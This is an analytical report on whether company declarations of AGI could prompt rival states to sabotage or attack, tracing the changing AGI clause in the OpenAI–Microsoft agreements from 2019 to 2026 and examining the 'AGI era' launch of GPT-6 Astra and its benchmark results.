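# Corporate and Contractual Declarations of AGI as Potential Strategic Triggers

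## What a declaration of AGI is and why it might matter to a rival state

A declaration of AGI is a statement by a company or its leaders that they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Companies usually address these statements to customers, investors and business partners, as OpenAI did at its "AGI era" launch in September 2026. Foreign governments hear them too, and the question for this report is whether a rival state could treat such a declaration as the moment to act, through sabotage, cyberattack or war.

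There is no agreed test for AGI, so two governments could take the same declaration to describe quite different systems. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Most of the definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of subjects, with some autonomy. The forecasts differ much more. Miles Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it fifteen to thirty years away.

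A rival would care because of what AGI might do for the state that controls it. Mueller lists four things enthusiasts expect from it: military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences that hold even against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. Together these might amount to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let the state impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that such an advantage is technically possible. They add that adversaries could still become more likely to take extreme action against the United States if they perceived American AI as a severe enough threat.

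A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In a pre-emptive war, it strikes because it believes it is about to be attacked. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* starts from a 1995 argument by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides value, so rational states should prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. Bargains can still fail, either because states hide or misstate their strength and resolve or because they cannot bind themselves to keep the deal. The second problem is worst when power is shifting. A state that will soon be much stronger can promise moderation today, but little will hold it to that promise later, so its rival may prefer a preventive war now, despite the destruction, to living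 at its mercy. Delaney thinks this creates a significant risk of war before any state reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability.

To act on that reasoning, the state that is falling behind has to know, at least roughly, when it will lose its chance to fight on tolerable terms. It also needs a casus belli, an event it can give its own people and everyone else as its ground for war, whether or not that event is the real cause.

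Two more terms explain how a statement alone could matter. A focal point is a marker on which people converge because each expects the others to notice it and act on it. Two friends who lose each other at a fair and can't phone each other will often both walk back to the main gate. The coffee stand would be just as good a meeting place, but each friend expects the other to think of the gate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A landlord could inform every tenant that the building is for sale by writing to each one privately, but if he announces it at a tenants' meeting, each tenant also sees that the others know, which makes organising a response much easier.

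### The missing moment

Nuclear weapons gave governments moments of this sort. The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test, in August 1949, but American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, and President Truman made the test public in September. A test happens at one time and in one place, and instruments in other countries can detect it even if the testing state says nothing.

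AI progress is much harder for outsiders to observe. Kreps writes that AI "lacks visible indicators, such as missile counts or deployments", because developers keep their meaningful progress in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that AI is hard to count, and add that even the available assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A spy who stole a laboratory's complete test results might therefore still not know what its systems could do.

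This matters most for a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which great powers would deter one another from trying to seize AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. The threat works only if each side can tell how close the other is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, objects that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's originators acknowledge. A reply on the same site, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, addresses a related doubt about whether states would make the effort to observe one another. It argues that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development, since that is their job even in quiet times. This is surely right about motive, but it doesn't establish how much the spies would find.

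Better spying would help if companies were hiding a threshold, but far less if no threshold existed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND analyst, sees "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. Many of its benefits would take years to arrive, because people must still validate discoveries and manufacture goods. On this view, neither side would gain the power to dominate on a single day, so there would be no day on which the other could know that it must strike now or never.

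*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a similar point from a more worried position. It argues that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. But it also argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because that depends on the size of the capability gap. The gap can grow intolerable without anyone being able to identify the day that happened.

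These forecasts about how the technology will develop could be wrong. AI that speeds up AI research might set off an "intelligence explosion", a self-reinforcing run of improvements. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's systems were evidently going through one. Mazarr concedes that "a single, profound threshold" could change his assessment. Mazarr and IAPS are also writing about superintelligence, which is more advanced than AGI. A rival might worry more about what an AGI declaration implied about the next system than about the system it described.

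The analysts disagree about whether the lack of a clear threshold for AGI reduces the danger. Mazarr expects leaders who see slow and uneven progress to feel less tempted to strike, though he also thinks that if both sides adopted a doctrine of threatened sabotage, the same vagueness would keep them close to paranoia. Kreps regards the long, unclear period before AGI as the most dangerous part of the process, because states that cannot tell what a rival has will assume the worst. If Mazarr is right, a public marker of AGI that leaders took seriously would remove one reason for their restraint. If Kreps is right, a marker that outsiders could check might reassure them, but one they could not check would add to the uncertainty.

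### What a declaration could add

A declaration might still supply the missing moment, even if the same model were running in the same data centre as the week before. There would be a date, and every government would know that every other government had heard the claim. Unlike the 1949 explosion, which was not announced, an announcement of AGI could have no event behind it that anyone outside the company could detect.

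Mueller's account of stability allows for this possibility, because he thinks deterrence depends less on how fast the world approaches AGI, or on the consequences of reaching it, than on what decision-makers believe about both. Some may already believe that there is a finish line and that somebody will cross it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes national security circles as picturing a sprint to "a clear finish line", won by the first country to introduce a discrete AGI capability. The paper rejects this picture and recommends planning for a marathon, in which the winner is whoever spreads AI most widely through the economy. But people who expect a finish line are likely to pay attention when a company says it has crossed one.

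One difficulty is that a company would make the declaration, while a rival state worries about a government. Mueller observes that AI firms have strong incentives to play up the military and economic promise of AGI, because doing so attracts investment, and that the American government has a relatively small voice. A well-informed rival would therefore discount a company's claims. It might also doubt, as Mueller suggests Chinese leaders could, that Washington would be able to control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory.

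But a rival may not separate the firm from the state so neatly. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. These military researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. AlphaGo had demonstrated its abilities, so their reaction is only indirect evidence of how Beijing would interpret a claim made without a demonstration. Still, it suggests that knowing a claim comes only from a company may reassure people abroad less than people at home.

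Declarations also differ in how much they commit the company. A company makes a formal declaration under a contract or through its board, and doing so can have consequences for the company. Under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ran from 2019 to 2026, for example, reaching AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights. An informal declaration is a remark in an interview or at a product launch, which spreads quickly but commits the speaker to very little. Directors and lawyers have some reason to be careful with a formal declaration because they might have to defend it, but they may be applying a definition written for commercial purposes, and they need not make the decision public straight away. A rival government looking for good evidence would prefer a formal declaration, though an informal one may work better as a signal that everyone hears at once.

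### From statement to response

The simplest path from a declaration to action by a rival state has five steps (statement, belief, coordination, justification and action), and the process can stop at any of them.

The statement has to be clear and prominent. If a chief executive says that AGI has "basically" arrived and takes it back the following week, no government has a date to work with.

Before treating a declaration of AGI as a threat, a rival state's leaders would have to accept more than the claim itself. Patell and Guest write that an adversary might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. A declaration bears mainly on whether the United States is on track. It provides little evidence about American intentions and cannot settle whether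 the advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

A leader who is alarmed all the same still needs ministers, commanders and perhaps allies to act with him. A well-known date could help them coordinate, since each can expect the others to see it as the time to decide. Even an official who thinks the company is bluffing may go along if he expects everyone else to act as if its claim were true.

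A government that had already decided to use force for other reasons, over Taiwan for instance, could cite an AGI declaration to justify it without believing the declaration. Because preventive war is usually illegal, the government would want to present the company's statement as proof of an imminent attack. It would have some trouble doing so, since a claim to have built a very capable computer program is not obviously such proof.

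Mueller's list of possible preventive attacks on AI development ranges from missile strikes on data centres to cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. He also suggests that, instead of attacking, China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it could, and trust itself to put the technology to better use. A declaration would give such a government a reason to spy harder, while an attack would damage the work it hoped to copy.

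A company that declares AGI is claiming that it already exists, so a rival may also conclude that it is too late to attack. Mazarr argues that a side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could stop the other from attacking at all. The attacker might instead be the state that is ahead. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges the probability of war low in absolute terms, but finds it relatively more likely that a state would fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In that case, the country whose company had made the declaration would strike first.

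## Contracts that turned on AGI, 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, was the closest thing yet to an official marker of AGI. The two companies revised it more than once, changing who had to confirm a declaration, what counted as AGI, whether Microsoft could object, and how much access to OpenAI's technology Microsoft stood to lose.

### 2019: a licence for technology short of AGI

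OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. According to the Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, the cost of research led it to set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and accept $1 billion and computing infrastructure from Microsoft. In July 2019, OpenAI said that building a product would change its focus, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead. Willison (2026) traced that phrase and its successors on OpenAI's website in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

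A licence for pre-AGI technology needs a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison objects that a contract needs something more concrete, but the 2019 contract repeats the charter's definition almost word for word. The 36-page agreement became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition.

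Nobody could apply that definition without making further choices. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wage bill. A system that beat people at nearly everything they do on a computer might still not qualify if nursing, building and farm work counted, because those jobs would require a robot. OpenAI had also written in February 2023, as VentureBeat noted, that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with a contract that needed a date for its arrival.

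Fortune (2024) reported that the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent would determine when the company had "attained AGI". Under the reported terms, Microsoft had no veto, though it could presumably have argued in court that the system didn't meet the definition.

The membership of this board could change very quickly. VentureBeat counted six directors in November 2023. Later that month, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned a few days later, and two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

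The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that if OpenAI's board had declared a model to be AGI, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had but got no rights to that model or its successors. Press accounts often say instead that Microsoft would have lost its access to OpenAI's technology. Even the narrower loss would have been serious. The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the technology through 2030 and had built Copilot and other products on it, and that the only risk to that access was a finding of AGI by the board.

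Microsoft accepted the risk because it seemed remote. According to The Information, its executives had few reservations in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. OpenAI had also been candid with investors about its priorities. In a 2018 term sheet, a trial exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), it advised them to think of an investment as being made "in the spirit of a donation" and added that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. For OpenAI the clause was a safeguard, and *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* describes its purpose as preventing commercial exploitation or abuse of whatever abilities emerged.

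### 2023: a second test, based on profit

In 2023 Microsoft committed another $10 billion to OpenAI, and the two companies revised their agreement without disclosing the new terms. In December 2024 The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that AGI would now count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

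WIRED, reporting on the contract in 2025, called this second test "sufficient AGI." It reported that the board would still decide whether OpenAI had built AGI as the charter defined it, and that OpenAI would also have to show that the system could generate the required profits. Microsoft had a say in whether OpenAI had shown this but could not unreasonably dispute it.

The $100 billion figure came from the structure of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which capped the returns of early investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed at the Musk trial, in which Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion. The profit test therefore protected Microsoft against a board that declared AGI before investors had any prospect of getting their money. Willison recalls a 2023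 hypothetical by the financial columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI pays its investors their capped return, parts ways with them and goes back to working for humanity.

However, a system's ability to generate a profit has to be forecast, and it depends on prices, running costs and competitors as well as on the system itself. If another company released an equally good model a month later, OpenAI's expected profits could collapse even though its own model had not changed.

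A foreign government would not have learned much about military power from the test either. A very popular shopping assistant might pass, while a system that could break into almost any computer network might fail if OpenAI thought it too dangerous to sell.

The agreement also limited Microsoft's own work on AGI. The clearest evidence is the companies' October 2025 announcement, which lists as a change that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". While the restriction lasted, Microsoft had little protection against a declaration of AGI, because it couldn't freely build a replacement for the technology it might lose.

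This gave OpenAI leverage. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* points out that the board could declare AGI to leave the contract, or use the possibility of a declaration to get better terms. OpenAI had reason to want better terms by 2025, because it hoped to restructure its for-profit arm and perhaps sell shares to the public. Microsoft had leverage too, since the restructuring needed its approval. The Decoder, citing a June 2025 report by The Information, wrote that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed.

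### October 2025: an expert panel and smaller stakes

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a settlement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and received a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Both companies published the same summary of the new agreement (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025).

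OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. The summary gives Microsoft no separate right to object. It also doesn't repeat the charter's definition or mention the profit test, so it's unclear which standard the panel would have applied.

The biggest change was that a declaration of AGI would no longer deny Microsoft access to the most valuable system OpenAI had built. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and would cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

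A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models. Until AGI, only Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and outside developers could connect their software to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's access to the confidential methods would expire in 2030 anyway.

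The research category excluded model architecture, model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and the code for running and adapting models, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those. But it included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. If OpenAI's first AGI were a system kept for its own researchers, verification could have ended Microsoft's rights to it. The published summary doesn't explain how this fits with the exclusion of model weights.

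The summary is also inconsistent about when rights would change. Research access and the revenue share would last until the panel *verified* AGI. Exclusivity would last "until" AGI, with no mention of who had to confirm it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, limits on the computing power behind its models would apply only until someone *declared* AGI. Read literally, an unverified declaration would have released Microsoft from those limits at once, which would have helped Microsoft and not OpenAI. The full contract may well settle these points, but the companies haven't published it.

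Each company now had a financial reason to want a particular answer. Verification would have let OpenAI stop sharing revenue and sell its models through other cloud providers. Microsoft would have lost that revenue and its exclusivity. For every $1 billion OpenAI no longer had to pay, Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI would have gained at most about $270 million in value. Neither company could trust the other to judge the question fairly, which is most likely why they brought in a panel.

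The companies didn't say how many members the panel would have, who would choose them, what evidence they would see, what criteria they would apply, or whether they would publish their findings. Nor did they announce that they had appointed anyone, so the panel may never have existed outside the contract. All of this would have affected whether the panel's approval made a declaration more credible abroad.

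### 2026: "unchanged", then apparently gone

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement confirming that the terms between them had not changed. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). The AGI clause was therefore still in force, but the companies had not published the current definition.

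Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that they did so because OpenAI planned to offer its products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft worried that this would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the changes personally. No report suggests that the companies thought AGI was about to arrive.

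The summary that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April 2026 doesn't contain the term AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft one through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. These payments are to continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

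Willison writes that, as far as he can tell, those last words mean the clause is dead. Directions on Microsoft (2026) draws the same inference, while *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls the phrase only "an apparent reference" to the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) says that the clause was officially removed, that no panel remains, and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

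The commentators are probably right about the main point. The October terms made exclusivity and the revenue share depend on AGI. Exclusivity has now ended without AGI, and the payments no longer depend on technical progress. Microsoft's licence to models and products already extended past AGI. Only the status of the research rights, which were to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, is unclear. The April summary mentions neither those rights nor the panel, so the published text doesn't support Exame's confidence about the panel. A small part of the clause could survive in the contract itself.

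Both companies gained from dropping the AGI clause. OpenAI could sell through Amazon and cap what it owed. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but it no longer had to worry that a board vote or a panel's finding would cut off its payments. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft was also becoming less dependent on OpenAI. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described another revision in late July, but the main change, the end of exclusivity, was already in the April terms.

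### One declaration under each version

If OpenAI's board had formally declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI on 3 September 2026, when the company began releasing it under the label "AGI era", the effect would have depended entirely on which version of the agreement applied.

| Terms | Who else would have to agree | What Microsoft would lose | What Microsoft would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nobody | Rights to Astra and later systems | Earlier technology |
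| 2023 | Microsoft, on the profit test, though it could not unreasonably refuse | Rights to Astra and later systems, if Astra passed both tests | Earlier technology |
| October 2025, confirmed in February 2026 | The expert panel | Exclusivity, the revenue share and research access | Models and products through 2032, including Astra |
| April 2026 | Nobody, because the published terms give a declaration no effect | Nothing in the published terms | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 and capped payments through 2030 |

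Under the 2019 terms, the board's vote on 3 September would have been enough to declare AGI. Microsoft could have sued, and a judge would have had to decide whether Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Until the court ruled, a foreign government would have seen a formal declaration that had immediate legal effect but that Microsoft disputed.

The 2023 terms would have slowed the process. After the board voted, OpenAI would have had to present evidence that Astra could generate about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft might have objected that the forecast was too optimistic. The two sides could then have spent months arguing about prices and market share to settle whether that objection was reasonable.

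Under the October 2025 terms, the claim would have gone to the panel. If the panel had rejected it, Microsoft would have kept its research access and its share of OpenAI's revenue. If the panel had verified it in, say, December 2026, both would have ended then. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the revenue share as 20 percent, so if OpenAI's yearly revenue were $50 billion, verification would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year.

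Under the terms in force that day, OpenAI would have continued to owe those payments until 2030 or until it reached the cap, and Microsoft would have kept its licence. A board resolution might still have had political or commercial effects, but it would no longer have had legal consequences under the agreement with Microsoft.

So the contract offered the clearest marker of AGI when people took AGI least seriously. Under the 2019 version, a single vote would have had drastic consequences. By the time OpenAI used the term AGI to launch a product, it apparently had no contract with Microsoft that required it to make the claim formally.

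### Amazon's second payment

OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon briefly seemed to contain a new AGI trigger. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, while OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon would pay the second tranche of its investment, $35 billion, only after a "Mandatory Funding Event". The public version of the agreement redacts the definition of that event.

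Some press reports described the hidden condition as the achievement of AGI. This was a natural guess given OpenAI's history with Microsoft, but Altman denied it. Amazon reportedly completed the investment in July 2026.

The completion fits Altman's denial, since it came without any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. It doesn't prove the denial, because the redacted text could allow for several events, and Amazon could have waived the condition. But if the payment depended on AGI, as in the press reading, and Amazon didn't waive the condition, someone at the two companies must have concluded, without telling the public, that OpenAI had achieved it.

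The episode shows how easily outsiders can infer an AGI trigger from a document they can't fully read. A foreign intelligence analyst would have seen a $35 billion payment, a secret condition and newspaper reports suggesting the condition was AGI. When the money arrived, the analyst could have taken it as evidence of a secret breakthrough. Redacting a contract to protect commercial terms can therefore create some of the suspicion that declaring AGI would.

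### Musk's request to a court

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, sued in a California state court to try to get the AGI clause enforced. He asked the court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so this finding would have excluded GPT-4 from the licence. In a May 2023 text message, now a trial exhibit, Musk had written that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

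His request pointed to a weakness in letting the board decide. A board on good terms with Microsoft might never declare AGI, however capable its models became, because doing so would damage OpenAI's most important partnership. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI could have had reasons to declare too late as well as too early. However, GPT-4 was a poor candidate for AGI. It could write and answer questions on many subjects, but it could not work unsupervised for long, so it is hard to see how it was "highly autonomous" or outperformed people at most paid work.

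No court answered the question. Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 and filed a federal one that August, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. AGI was central to OpenAI's stated mission, and so to Musk's claim that the company had betrayed that mission. Yet as closing arguments began, The Information reported that AGI had "eluded direct discussion" in the courtroom. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

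On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial, and that Musk planned to appeal. The jury did not decide whether any OpenAI system was, or had ever been, AGI.

The trial produced the 2019 contract, which the companies had not released in seven years. The later agreements are still known only through summaries and press reports. GeekWire cautions that one batch of documents from the case was a partial record that Musk's side had chosen to support his claims.

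A ruling in Musk's favour would have been an unusual declaration of AGI because it would have come from an American court, over the objections of the company that built the system. A rival government that dismisses company announcements as advertising could not have dismissed the ruling on those grounds, though it might have noticed that the judge was interpreting a contract and had no special means of testing the technology.

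### The charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI, and this one would take effect before anyone had built it. OpenAI says it is concerned that the last stage of development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

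The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but it suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It names nobody outside OpenAI to make this forecast. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the other project's values and safety practices were good enough. It could avoid the obligation by judging that the rival was further away, or less careful, than the rival claimed.

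The promise in OpenAI's charter appears to still stand. Willison found in April 2026 that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019. But the promise is a public statement of principle, not a contract with any particular laboratory, so competitors have no obvious way to enforce it. OpenAI has never announced that another project met the condition, though several rivals say that they are close to AGI and that they put safety first.

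The charter doesn't restrict the promise to American projects, so a Chinese laboratory could qualify in principle. But OpenAI's founders were already thinking of China as a competitor. In a July 2017 email that The Verge lists among the exhibits, Musk wrote that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, suggested a path for OpenAI that ended in a "government project" at an unspecified date.

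Those exchanges make it more likely that OpenAI would assist another American company. If it did, two of the leading laboratories would combine their work because they thought AGI was probably less than two years away. OpenAI would intend this to slow a dangerous race. Officials in Beijing could see it as the start of the government project that Brockman had mentioned, and it might alarm them more than a declaration of AGI would, since two competitors would be giving up their independence because of a forecast.

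## Company leaders' public claims to have reached AGI

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by telling reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026) and Fried (2026) both quoted the line in their headlines. The remark was at most an informal declaration of AGI, and it had no effect on Microsoft's rights because the AGI clause had apparently ended four months earlier.

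### The briefing and the launch page

Brockman also made several weaker claims at the same briefing. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. According to Fried, he told reporters "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that he left readers to decide whether the model qualified, then added "I think we're there".

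Someone also asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to The New Stack's account, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman didn't say yes or no, but replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* describes Brockman as softening his declaration when reporters pushed him. But Fried and The New Stack both place "Welcome to the AGI era", his one unqualified line, at the very end of the briefing, so he had probably made his qualifications before he said it.

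Brockman had made a similar claim before Astra's launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He was vaguer about the date in that interview, where he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI's founders had once imagined a single point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". These remarks would give a government little help in deciding when to act.

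OpenAI's written material was more cautious. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the world's most intelligent and aligned model and listed its test scores. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. The launch text on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, came closest to doing so when it described a phased rollout "helping ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". That could mean that Astra is AGI, or it could just repeat OpenAI's mission statement, which has contained similar words for years.

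Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay about Astra that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. He described a personal AGI for everyone as still to come.

The statements that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made around the launch of Astra are hard to reduce to one position on AGI. A few days before the launch, he said on the Sources podcast that the term was very poorly defined at best and that he had been about to call it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a copy of a Guardian report. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that he said in the same interview that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close,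 at least", and that declaring it would have no significance. But he told important customers at a preview of Astra that he expected it to be the first model to invent new things that matter, and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

### The evidence for Astra

Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The AI plays turn-based games it has never seen and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It scores better if it uses fewer moves. People can solve all of the games.

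ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can carry over from one turn to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, where OpenAI's own software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long conversations. Forlini gives 66% for the Standard run, but ARC Prize's own figure is the better one to use.

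Nearly all of the difference seems to come from memory. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. On the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none".

Business Standard compares the adapter to a person remembering what they have just tried, and human players did have their memories. The higher score is therefore a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, while the lower one is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and Astra did not solve them.

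Astra's score is also hard to compare with those of older models. Press reports of the launch compared Astra's result with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, one user quoted a note from OpenAI estimating that Sol would score about 30% with the harness OpenAI used for Astra. If the quotation is accurate, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% on one harness and from about 30% to 99.9% on the other. Both gains are large, but smaller than a jump from 7.8% to 99.9%. Franzen adds that in August Nvidia had reported 100% on the benchmark's public games with its own agent system, which suggests how much the software around a model can contribute. ARC Prize tested Astra on games it keeps mostly private.

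ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who completed them. But the foundation wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't.

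OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Game results are weak evidence of that, and tests of office work are more relevant. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. Goldstuck reports that Sol scored 53.6% and 18.1% on the same tests. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

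These results show fast progress. They don't seem to show that the system already outperforms people at most paid work, though that can't be ruled out without human scores on the same tests. The charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and Goldstuck notes that, according to OpenAI, Astra "waits for your input" at important decisions. This may be a safety measure rather than a limit on what Astra can do.

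Independent results were mixed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as Sol. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 66. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol had on the company's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Goldstuck writes that Astra made much larger gains in coding-agent work and in using computers.

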